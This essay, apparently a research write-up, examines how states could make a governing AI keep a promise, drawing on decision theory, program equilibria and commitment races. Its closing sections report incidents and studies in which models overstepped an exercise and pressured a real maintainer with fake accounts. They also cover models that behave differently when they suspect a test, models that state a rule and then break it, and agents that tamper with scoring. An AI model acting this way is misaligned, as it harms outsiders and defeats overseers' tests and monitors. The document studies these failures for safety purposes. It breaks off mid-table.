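A weighted average can also produce results that one side would never have agreed to. In the running example, each state's payoff is proportional to its share. If the AI gave the declining power a weight of 0.6 and the rising power 0.4, the declining power would get the whole good rather than 60 percent of it, because each unit would add more to the average if it went to that side. With a weight of 0.49, it would get nothing. The AI would divide the good 60 to 40 if it scored each side's payoff by the logarithm of its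 share, so that each extra unit mattered less the more that side already had. The negotiators would therefore have to agree on the form of the utility functions as well as the weights. They would also need a common scale, since doubling all of one side's scores has the same effect as doubling its weight, and each side would have reason to exaggerate how much it cared.

A few weeks after proposing mergers, Dai described a similar difficulty in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008). One AI wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. Each scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. A merged AI that averaged their scores would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even by a tiny margin. The AI with the less promising goal would foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept a coin toss between the goals,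 but an AI that maximizes an average score never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of the two options.

Differences of belief also cause trouble. In Dai's second case, two AIs find a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them, and trying a combination costs 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. Separately, each would try its own, because it expects to gain 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and try neither. Similarly, if two states disagreed about which of several defenses would protect them, their joint AI might build none.

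Deciding what a state's interests are is a more political difficulty. If the rising power's AI valued the welfare of the declining power's people, it might conclude that conquest by a richer and better-run neighbor would be good for them, and the rising power's leaders would have strong reason to encourage this belief. Ruling it out would require the AI to value the declining power's independence as well as its people's prosperity, which would reopen the arguments about what sovereignty means.

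The proposal also assumes that engineers can find and edit the AI's goals. Leskelä writes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that merging suits transparent agents whose goals have a compact formal representation, such as a utility function. It is poorly suited to systems that acquire their abilities through large-scale training and may be as opaque as human brains. Leskelä thinks advanced AI systems might later redesign themselves to be more transparent, perhaps because this would help them make deals. Until then, a state could train its AI to behave as if it valued its rival's interests, but it could not directly set a weight in the AI's goals to 0.6.

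### Decision procedure

An AI that shared its leaders' goals and had no list of forbidden actions might still keep a promise if it chose its actions differently. Patell and Guest assume that once the rising power is strong, it decides again whether to keep its promise. By then it has already benefited from being believed, so only the gain from betrayal is left to consider. They note that in game theory, a commitment is credible when keeping it would be rational at the time it falls due.

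The philosopher Derek Parfit described the resulting trap in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a case known as *Parfit's hitchhiker*. A man is stranded in a desert, and a passing driver would take him home for a reward. He has no money with him, so he can only promise to pay when they arrive. He always does what is best for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. Paying will not benefit him once he is home, so he knows he will not pay. The driver can tell this and leaves him there. An agent that works out its best action anew at each step loses the ride because it would not pay afterward. A rising power is in a similar position while its rival can still attack.

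#### Constrained maximization

David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a rational person would therefore choose to be a *constrained maximizer* rather than a *straightforward maximizer*. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for itself at the time. A constrained maximizer keeps fair and mutually beneficial agreements with those it expects to keep them too, even when it could gain by cheating. This disposition brings benefits only if others can recognize it. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guessing.

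The running example shows roughly how accurate the declining power's judgment has to be. The rising power gets 4 if it keeps a promise of 0.6, 3 if its rival attacks, and 0.4 + 8.1 = 8.5 if it keeps the promise for the first period and then takes 0.9 in every later period. Suppose the declining power judges the AI's disposition correctly with probability a, and attacks if it thinks the AI will break the promise. A promise-keeping AI then brings the rising power 4a + 3(1 − a) on average, and a promise-breaking one brings it 3a + 8.5(1 − a). Keeping promises is the better disposition only if a is above about 0.85. If the declining power started with even odds, an accuracy of 0.85 would leave a 15% chance that an AI it judged trustworthy would betray it, which is within the 22% it can tolerate at a share of 0.6.

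#### Functional and updateless decision theory

*Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in a 2017 paper of that name, gives a similar result without a special rule about agreements. The agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure and asks which output would have the best consequences wherever that output makes a difference. In the desert case, the output determines both whether the man pays when he gets home and what the driver predicts, because she is predicting that same output. Paying costs him the reward but gets him out of the desert, so a man who follows the theory pays.

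Dai proposed the related *updateless decision theory* in 2009. An updateless agent follows the plan that looked best before it learned how things would turn out, so it does not change its plan when it discovers that it is safely home.

If later leaders ordered a governing AI of this kind to take the 0.9 per period, it would refuse, reasoning that an AI that obeyed such an order would have provoked a war at the start. In a sense, it would still be serving the leaders' interests as they stood before the shift in power.

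Many philosophers would call the refusal irrational, because the declining power has already waited and nothing the AI does now can change that. Parfit accepted that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In another of his examples, a man threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him irrational for a while, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that does not make what he does under its influence rational, and Parfit made the same criticism of Gauthier. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that agents who follow it predictably do better, since they get home while the others stay in the desert.

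A declining power does not need to settle this dispute, because it cares only about what the AI will do. But the AI's own view could affect how long the promise lasts. Unlike an AI that thought keeping the promise was right, one that saw its promise-keeping as a useful defect would have reason to repair it once the danger had passed, or to leave it out of a successor system.

Even then, the promise would depend on the AI's beliefs about its rival. Functional decision theory recommends paying the driver because her decision depended on an accurate prediction of whether the man would pay. If she had been unable to read his intentions, or would have driven him home anyway, the theory would recommend not paying. Later leaders could therefore try to persuade the AI that the declining power had never understood its code, or had been too weak to attack in any case. The promise would be least secure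 for a rival with poor engineers, which might need it most. Evidence that the rival had examined the AI would strengthen the promise, which is one reason for interest in programs that can read each other's code.

An AI that can bind itself in this way may also be able to commit to threats that it would otherwise have no reason to carry out. Leskelä warns that better ways to commit make both promises and threats more workable. A declining power would want to know that the procedure it was inspecting would not later be used to extort concessions from it.

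### Capabilities

Removing an ability would make the AI's intentions matter less. A system that did not know how to disable a rival's nuclear forces could not do so, whoever gave the order, and the rising power's leaders would have no wording to reinterpret. The difficulty is removing one ability while leaving closely related ones intact.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described its new model in the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during this process and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the later training. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it removed both from the training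 while keeping ordinary programming tasks.

It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
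|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The score rose by 57 points between the two generations with the security material included, and removing the material reduced that gain by less than 10 points. Moonshot wanted only to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do, so a state that tried harder could probably remove more of the gain. But the size of the remaining gain suggests that much of the skill came from general programming ability, so a list of the files that engineers had left out would do little to reassure a rival.

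Military power is even harder to separate from general ability. An AI with no knowledge of weapons could still help develop better sensors, materials or engines, which human engineers could put to military use. Chips that enforced limits on what AI systems can do would not solve this problem, and Patell and Guest note that such chips might need several more years of development.

A governing AI is poorly suited to having its military knowledge removed, because the state relies on it for defense. An AI that knew too little about war to threaten the declining power could not protect its own country from anyone else. Removal therefore makes most sense for a narrow ability that is useful mainly for a disarming first strike, such as tracking a rival's missile submarines. But a state might also want to track those submarines to defend itself.

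### Weapons that fire only in defense

The remaining option is to leave the AI's skills and goals unchanged and restrict the weapons it controls, as with Drexler's active shields. Drexler observed in 1987 that defense had traditionally required weapons that were also useful for attack. An order to strike first would have no effect on active shields, whether it came from a general or the governing AI.

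Patell and Guest see a partial precedent in permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization. But these locks only control who within a state can use the weapon, whereas an active shield would have to stop the state itself.

This would reassure a rival only if the shields made up enough of the arsenal that the state could not attack with its remaining weapons. The rival would also need to be confident that the weapons had these limits, that nobody could tamper with them, and that the state was not building unrestricted replacements. Unrestricted replacements are a concern with AI systems too, though a copy of a program may be harder to find than a missile factory.

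The rising power might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, or an enemy might hide a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would have reason to argue for criteria it secretly knew how to exploit.

Simple geographic limits would be harder to fool, but a missile that can never enter the declining power's airspace could not be used to retaliate against it. A rising power that restricted all its missiles this way would give up its nuclear deterrent against the rival most likely to attack it, so it would probably accept geographic limits on only some of its weapons. A true shield would still allow retaliation, but only if it could recognize an attack.

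Drexler suggested to Patell and Guest that the shields could be good enough if a defensive use would probably succeed and a first strike would probably fail. A state could also combine the shields with a treaty-following AI. If each had a 30% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, both would fail 9% of the time, well below the 22% that the declining power can tolerate at a share of 0.6. But most treaties that restrain a state would let it defend itself, so a convincing fake attack could release both the AI and the weapons. The second safeguard would help much more if it relied on different evidence, such as sensors that the declining power had supplied.

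## Commitments by showing source code

The most direct way for a rising power to let its rival check a binding would be to show the rival the governing AI's source code. Since the 1980s, researchers have studied what players can achieve when they act through programs that read each other's code. Their results explain how a readable AI could make both promises and threats believable.

### Programs that read each other

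The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes one version in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Two strangers, A and B, each choose once between taking $1 for themselves and giving the other $3. The table shows what A gets, then what B gets.

| | B gives | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
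| A takes | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Taking pays a player $1 more than giving, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players therefore both take (defect) and end up with $1 each, although they would have had $3 each if both had given (cooperated).

In a *program game*, each player submits a computer program, which receives the other program's code before picking a move. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this can make cooperation stable. His program compares the other program with itself, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both get $3. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most $1, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz called such a stable combination of programs a *program equilibrium*. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* compares it to a legal contract, which each side commits to honor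 on condition that the other does too.

Even a trivial difference breaks this arrangement. If one player's file contains an extra space or a comment, the programs no longer match and both defect. They also defect if one player writes "cooperate if the programs are equal, otherwise defect" and the other writes "defect if the programs differ, otherwise cooperate", though the two rules mean the same thing. Players who can talk beforehand could agree on the exact text, but two states could hardly do this for their governing AIs, which would differ in many ways and change with every update.

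Checking the opponent's code for some other surface feature is no safer. Oesterheld told AXRP that in one early tournament, many programs looked for a particular word in the opponent's code. As he remembers it, the winning program contained such words and defected anyway.

### Cooperation by proof

A sturdier program would examine what the other program does instead of how its code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) analyzes one called FairBot. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

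It is less obvious what happens when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. A result in logic called Löb's theorem removes the difficulty. If a proof system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then by this theorem it can also prove P itself. The argument for two FairBots has five steps:

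1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. By design, the first FairBot cooperates if B is provable, and the second cooperates if A is provable.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both FairBots cooperate.
4. The proof system can work this out from the two programs. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
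5. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Each FairBot finds a proof and cooperates.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use different proof systems. They don't need unlimited time either. Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version of the argument works when each program checks only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

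FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though it could safely exploit that program. Barasz and colleagues see this as a flaw, so they designed PrudentBot, which before cooperating also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. A state thinking of binding itself to unconditional restraint would want to know whether its rival might act like PrudentBot.

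The outcome also depends on which move the program tries to prove. A government might prefer a more trusting rule, under which its AI keeps the peace unless it can prove that the rival's AI will attack. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of rule using computer-checked proofs. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove the other will defect end up defecting against each other. The five steps above apply with the moves exchanged, so each program finds a proof that the other will defect, and defects. If one of these trusting programs meets a program that defects unless it can prove cooperation, the trusting program cooperates and the other defects.

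These results may not carry over directly to real AI systems. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

### Cooperation by simulation

Running the other program is easier than proving something about it. But if two programs each begin by running the other, neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this problem by adding a little randomness. His program has two rules:

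1. With a small probability, say 5%, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate how the other program would act against this one, and copy its move.

When two copies meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. Each step has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so there are 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

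In the dollar game, a program that always defects against this one receives the $3 gift 5% of the time and averages $1.15. A program that always cooperates gets $3. A program that sometimes cooperates gets something in between, so the best response is to always cooperate. This holds as long as the probability in the first rule is below two thirds, but raising it gives more away to defectors.

The method also works on programs that nobody can interpret. Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it is compatible with cooperation by proof. In the simplest case, a proof-based program looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the other program will too. This is easy to prove about the simulating program, which cooperates either by chance or because it copies the other program. Two states could therefore cooperate even if their engineers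 had chosen different methods.

With three players, the original version may never finish running. Each program has to simulate two others, so with a 5% chance of stopping, every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average. If a program saves effort by simulating only one other player, chosen at random, and that player defects, the program can't determine whether the defection was meant to punish the third player. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. A rising power that faced several worried rivals would need something like this if it wanted all of them to cooperate conditionally.

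### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz also proved a general result called a *folk theorem*. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can produce any set of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce these payoffs by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, and each player must get at least what it could guarantee itself if the others tried to minimize its payoff.

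In the dollar game, each player can secure $1 by taking, so the theorem allows mutual cooperation but also many lopsided outcomes. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and averages $1.80, while the other cooperates only 60% of the time and averages $3.40. The first player accepts this because the other's program would otherwise always defect.

In the running example, suitable programs could likewise support any promised share between 0.5 and 0.7, the range both sides prefer to war. Readable code would thus solve the commitment problem, but the two powers would still have to argue over how to divide a surplus of 2.

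Readable code does not guarantee peace either, because nobody gains by being the only player to submit a cooperative program. Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria among eight programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. In one group of equilibria both players always cooperate, in another both always defect, and in one other equilibrium they both cooperate 61% of the time. The researchers then simulated evolution, in which programs with above-average payoffs became more common, and every population they tried reached full cooperation. Two states facing a single shift in power would not have many generations to find the better equilibrium, so they would have to negotiate it.

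The theorem assumes that the programs always finish running and that everyone knows what each outcome is worth to everyone else. States often lack this knowledge, which is the other main cause of war that Fearon identified. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the theory to players with private information, whose programs can also reveal or withhold that information depending on the other side's program.

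### What the rising power would have to show

The running example is simpler than the Prisoner's Dilemma in that only one side has to read the other's program. Before the rising power's promise falls due, the declining power has to decide whether to attack, so it needs to read the rising power's code. If the code commits the AI to a share of 0.6, the declining power can see that waiting is worth 6 and attacking is worth 5. Since the two sides don't have to predict each other, neither Löb's theorem nor random simulation is necessary.

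The promise does not have to be conditional either. In the dollar game, an unconditional cooperator is easy to exploit because the other player gains $1 by defecting. But after the shift in power, attacking would be worth only 1 to the declining power, while continued peace would be worth 6. It would therefore leave an unconditionally restrained neighbor alone, as long as that neighbor's AI still defended itself. If the AI would not even fight back, the declining power could demand everything.

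The declining power may have easier ways to do harm, such as sabotage or stealing the AI. Suppose it could gain 1 from sabotage in the first period. Under an unconditional promise of 0.6 per period, it would get 7 if it sabotaged and 6 if it didn't. To prevent this, the rising power needs a conditional program, such as one that cuts the share to 0.48 in all later periods if sabotage occurs. The saboteur would then get 0.6 + 9 × 0.48 + 1 = 5.92, slightly less than 6.

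Such a condition gives later leaders a reason to fake an act of sabotage. With a cut to 0.48, a successful fake would gain them only 0.12 per period and leave the declining power with 4.92 in total. If the binding otherwise held, the declining power would prefer to wait even if it believed there was a 90% chance of such a fraud. If the condition instead canceled the promise, a fake would leave the declining power with 1.5, and it would wait only if the chance were no more than 22%. A rising power that wants to be believed should therefore make the penalties in its program no larger than it needs to deter the other side.

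The program could also respond to what the declining power was going to do, as FairBot does, instead of what it had already done. The rising power would then have to read its rival's plans, but a government run by people has no source code. Oesterheld told AXRP that governments do have something comparable. Constitutions and laws limit what a government can do, and a policy such as refusing to negotiate with terrorists specifies in advance how it will respond. But people can break or reinterpret such rules, so a rising power would learn less from them than it would reveal by showing its own AI's source code.

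### Credible threats and commitment races

An AI that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. In another program equilibrium of the dollar game, one player submits a program that cooperates only 35% of the time, and only with programs that always cooperate in return. The other player averages $1.05 by complying, rather than the $1 they would get by refusing, and the extortionist averages $3.65.

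The declining power could do something similar if it could bind itself. Suppose it demands a share of 0.69 and threatens to attack if it gets less. Without binding itself, its threat is not credible, because it would rather accept 0.51 (worth 5.1) than attack (worth 5). If it verifiably handed the decision to an AI that would attack unless the declining power received at least 0.69, the rising power would have to accept 3.1 or fight for 3. If only one side can bind itself, it can claim almost the whole surplus of 2. If both can, each has a reason to do it first.

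Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that this could lead agents to rush into commitments they have not thought through, sometimes with disastrous results. He considers agents that care only about the expected consequences of their actions, and not, for example, about whether someone maliciously brought about the choice they face. Such an agent gives in to a threat once the other side has committed to it, so others gain by threatening it. The agent therefore wants to commit first. In a note added in September 2020, Kokotajlo called this problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

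If the declining power had bound itself to attack if offered less than 0.69, and the rising power had bound itself to offer no more than 0.51, they would go to war even though both preferred any share in between to war. Irreversible bindings make such a mistake worse because neither government could back down after discovering it.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposes a solution in which each side settles its own commitment before it looks at the other's, so that nobody can influence it with a threat. In an April 2025 note at the top of the post, the author reports a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might keep a small conflict between two commitments from escalating into disaster. A declining power could hardly follow this advice anyway, because it has to read the rising power's program to be reassured.

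Once states knew how to bind an AI, they could also press others to do it. A government that cannot bind its successors has a good excuse for refusing to try. The technology would remove that excuse, and a strong state could demand that a weaker one permanently bind its AI to give up territory or obey foreign orders. The weaker state would still be bound if it later recovered its strength or discovered that the threat had been a bluff. A state might protect itself by using an AI that predictably refuses to give in to threats, since others would then gain nothing by threatening it. But its engineers would have to make the AI distinguish extortion from a frightened neighbor's reasonable request for security, and the two governments would probably disagree about whether a particular demand was extortion.

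Conditional commitments can also harm third parties. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that when shops promise to match their competitors' prices, which looks like competition, the monopoly price can become the best choice for every seller. Two powers with readable AIs could similarly enforce an agreement to divide up a weaker neighbor.

### Safe Pareto improvements

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that credible commitments could make conflict worse by letting several parties lock in incompatible demands. It studies a remedy called a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change in how the parties act that makes none of them worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done.

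*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains the idea with the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but both suffer if neither does. Suppose you can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. You can't tell which is better for them without knowing how they would play. A safe improvement is better for them however they would play, so you can choose it without knowing.

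The two powers might face a game of this kind. Suppose each AI either insists on favorable terms or yields. If it insists, the declining power's AI demands 0.68, and the rising power's AI concedes only 0.52. If both yield, they settle on 0.6. The table lists the declining power's payoff first.

| | Rising power yields | Rising power insists |
|---|---|---|
| Declining power yields | 6, 4 | 5.2, 4.8 |
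| Declining power insists | 6.8, 3.2 | 5, 3 (war) |

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes "renegotiation" programs for such situations. When two of these programs interact, they first compute the default outcome and, if it is wasteful, replace it with one that is better for both. Here the two AIs might replace the war with a limited conflict that destroys half as much and is worth 5.5 and 3.5 to the two sides. All other outcomes would stay the same, so neither side could lose by adding renegotiation to its program.

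This is safe only if the clause does not change what the AIs demand. If they treated a clash as worth 5.5 and 3.5 when choosing their demands, each would do better by insisting, whatever the other did. They would then always clash, and both would be worse off than if they had yielded and received 6 and 4. Each AI must therefore choose its demand as though a clash still meant full war, and each government must be able to check that the other's AI does so. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rely on commitments others can verify only afterwards. Such commitments would require less openness in advance, but they would do little to reassure a state that might not survive a broken promise.

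Safe improvements could make a commitment race much less destructive, but they don't remove the advantage of committing first. If the declining power insists and the rising power yields, the payoffs are still 6.8 and 3.2.

### Experiments with language models

Until recently, people had to write the programs for such games. Language models can now write them, and researchers have begun to test how well the models read and respond to each other's code.

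In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could predict a program's behavior from its code alone. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed the comments and the programs' names, and 84% of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code.

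These figures are close to the 85% accuracy at which promise-keeping became the better disposition in the running example. But a governing AI would be far harder to read than these programs, and its makers might be trying to mislead whoever reads its code. On the other hand, o4-mini is a 2025 model, and current models would probably do better.

The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, in ten independent runs of ten rounds each. Before writing a new program, each agent could study its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The agents' programs played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take a coin that gives them one point but makes the other player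 lose two.

Only the deceptive agents often wrote code meant mainly to mislead a reader, yet they did not earn much more than their opponents. They and the plain payoff maximizers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the results to simulate evolution, a population in the Prisoner's Dilemma could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, and in the Coin Game the payoff maximizers took over completely.

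The programs also analyzed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less later, as the agents adapted to what they had seen. A declining power could not learn this way, because it might not get another chance after the first betrayal.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested a situation with a greater imbalance of power. One player, the dictator, decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, and the other, the recipient, has no say. The nine strategies were short texts in ordinary language. The model Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' texts and determined what the dictator would do. Every strategy played both roles against every other strategy and against itself.

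The winning strategy shared with exactly those strategies that would share with it. The strategy that always shared came eighth, and the one that always took everything came last, because only the one that always shared gave it anything. Three of the seven conditional strategies took everything from the strategy that always shared, some of them because it also rewarded exploiters.

The results seem encouraging for a weak state that faces a dominant one, but they depend on players switching between the roles of dictator and recipient. In Glass's game, a recipient gains about five times as much from an act of sharing as the dictator loses, so a player benefits from a reputation for sharing. A state with a permanent decisive advantage would never be the recipient. It would have this reason to share only if it thought it might one day face someone stronger who could examine its record.

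Less detailed information may also help. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. In one version, the researchers told each agent that both had taken the same test, and how similar the other's decision-making was to its own, as a percentage. But a rising power could build an AI that resembled its rival's on such a test while treating promises differently, so a similarity score would be weak evidence for a government deciding whether to attack.

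### What the theory takes for granted

In a program game, the programs that the players exchange make the moves. Nothing ensures this between states. The rising power could show its rival one program and run another, or keep a second AI in secret. It could also prepare a betrayal before the inspection. Leskelä notes that an AI might make itself completely transparent after secretly changing something relevant in its environment, and a search of its code would not reveal that change.

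Duclaux and colleagues prove that this assumption matters. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the stable outcomes in which neither player picks its program at random are exactly those of the ordinary game, where nobody shows any code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual defection. The researchers also simulated cases in which programs had partial information about each other. With narrow exceptions, more transparency raised both the highest level of cooperation that could be stable and the level that simulated evolution produced. Partial openness may therefore help, as long as it reveals how the AI will behave.

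The theory also assumes that the reader can work out what the code will do. A rival that could not understand a neural network's workings might run it in test situations instead. Duclaux and colleagues use this kind of testing to illustrate how a change can escape detection, because a program can behave well on every test and differently on other inputs. Tests can deter betrayal only if the AI cannot tell them from real situations.

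## Checking how the rewritten AI will behave

Suppose the rising power gives its rival a complete and genuine copy of its governing AI. Whether the government actually runs on that AI is a separate problem. The copy consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The rival can read the program, but it only specifies how to multiply and add the numbers, and it could be identical for an AI that would keep the government's commitment and one that would break it. The difference between them is in the weights. A training process set these, rather than an engineer, by adjusting them a little at a time until the AI produced the results its makers wanted.

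### What the weights reveal

The declining power could still learn a lot from the weights. It could run the AI on any input, as often as it liked, without the owner watching. It could record every intermediate calculation, or change some of the weights and see how the AI's behavior changed. Given the same input and the same random numbers, its copy would respond exactly as the original would, so the declining power could find out how the AI would respond to a particular order in a particular situation.

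Experiments cannot check how the rewritten AI would respond to every possible order and situation, because each one tests only a single case. The AI's weights therefore reveal less about its behavior than the readable code that the theory of program games assumes.

Large-scale training has produced AI systems that may be as hard to read as brains. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* but still cannot explain most of what the network does. Nobody could use a snapshot of a salamander's brain to predict the animal's next action, let alone what it would want an hour later. Leskelä explains that early writers on AI safety had often expected advanced AI to rest on a theory of how intelligence works, which might have let one system read another.

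The comparison is slightly too pessimistic, because engineers can copy an AI, rewind it and run it again, which biologists can't do with a salamander. Building the AI from separate modules might also make it easier to understand. Leskelä doubts that this would be enough, because an effective agent's abilities are hard to separate and the agent could use a trustworthy module for an untrustworthy purpose.

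### Testing the AI in simulated crises

The simplest use of the copy is to test it in invented crises and see whether it keeps the promise. A recent investigation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much such tests can reveal and where they mislead.

In July 2026, the institute gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left the model's internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

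Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, then built 100 fully simulated scenarios to test whether other models would do the same. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
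|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Forbidden or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Forbidden or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Forbidden or harmful |

Two models scored zero for different reasons. GPT-5.5 sometimes prepared an attack, then gave up mainly because it expected the attack to fail. A declining power would want to know whether a governing AI holds back for this reason, since a dominant state would face fewer obstacles.

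#### AIs that recognize a test

Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but their output also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their makers intend. Such mentions appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say with confidence whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognizing a test.

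An AI could break its promise much more often in a real crisis than in tests. Suppose it always keeps the promise when it suspects a test and breaks it half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects nine tests out of ten, it will break the promise in only 5% of them. If it didn't suspect a test during a real crisis, it would break the promise 50% of the time.

More realistic tests would help, but a governing AI would be hard to fool. It would normally receive large amounts of detailed information from ministries, satellites and military bases, and foreign testers would have to fake all of it. In the institute's tests, another AI, Claude Opus 5, generated the simulated world, and GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated.

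The opposite mistake is also dangerous, because an AI that believes nothing is real may break a rule. Mythos 5 often decided that the maintainer was an invented character. One of its reasons was that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many real programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue its task. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and warn that it can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning for signs of misconduct.

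Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier break-ins that followed a similar pattern. Testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to real systems. Later leaders could deliberately deceive the AI in this way by presenting a real attack on the declining power as a war game. To prevent this, the binding could make the AI refuse simulated attacks as well, but then the rising power's armed forces could not use it in exercises that included an attack.

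#### Asking the AI what it would do

If asked whether it would keep the promise, the AI may give an answer that doesn't match its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the point just before its attack and added facts to its notes, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four additions, it usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked every time, even with 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

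Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said an attack would do real harm. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models in earlier tests by the institute broke the rules of their exercises, and when asked afterwards, they called this wrong less than half the time. An interview can therefore show that a governing AI understands its promise, but not that the AI will keep it.

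### From test results to q

More general figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

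| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
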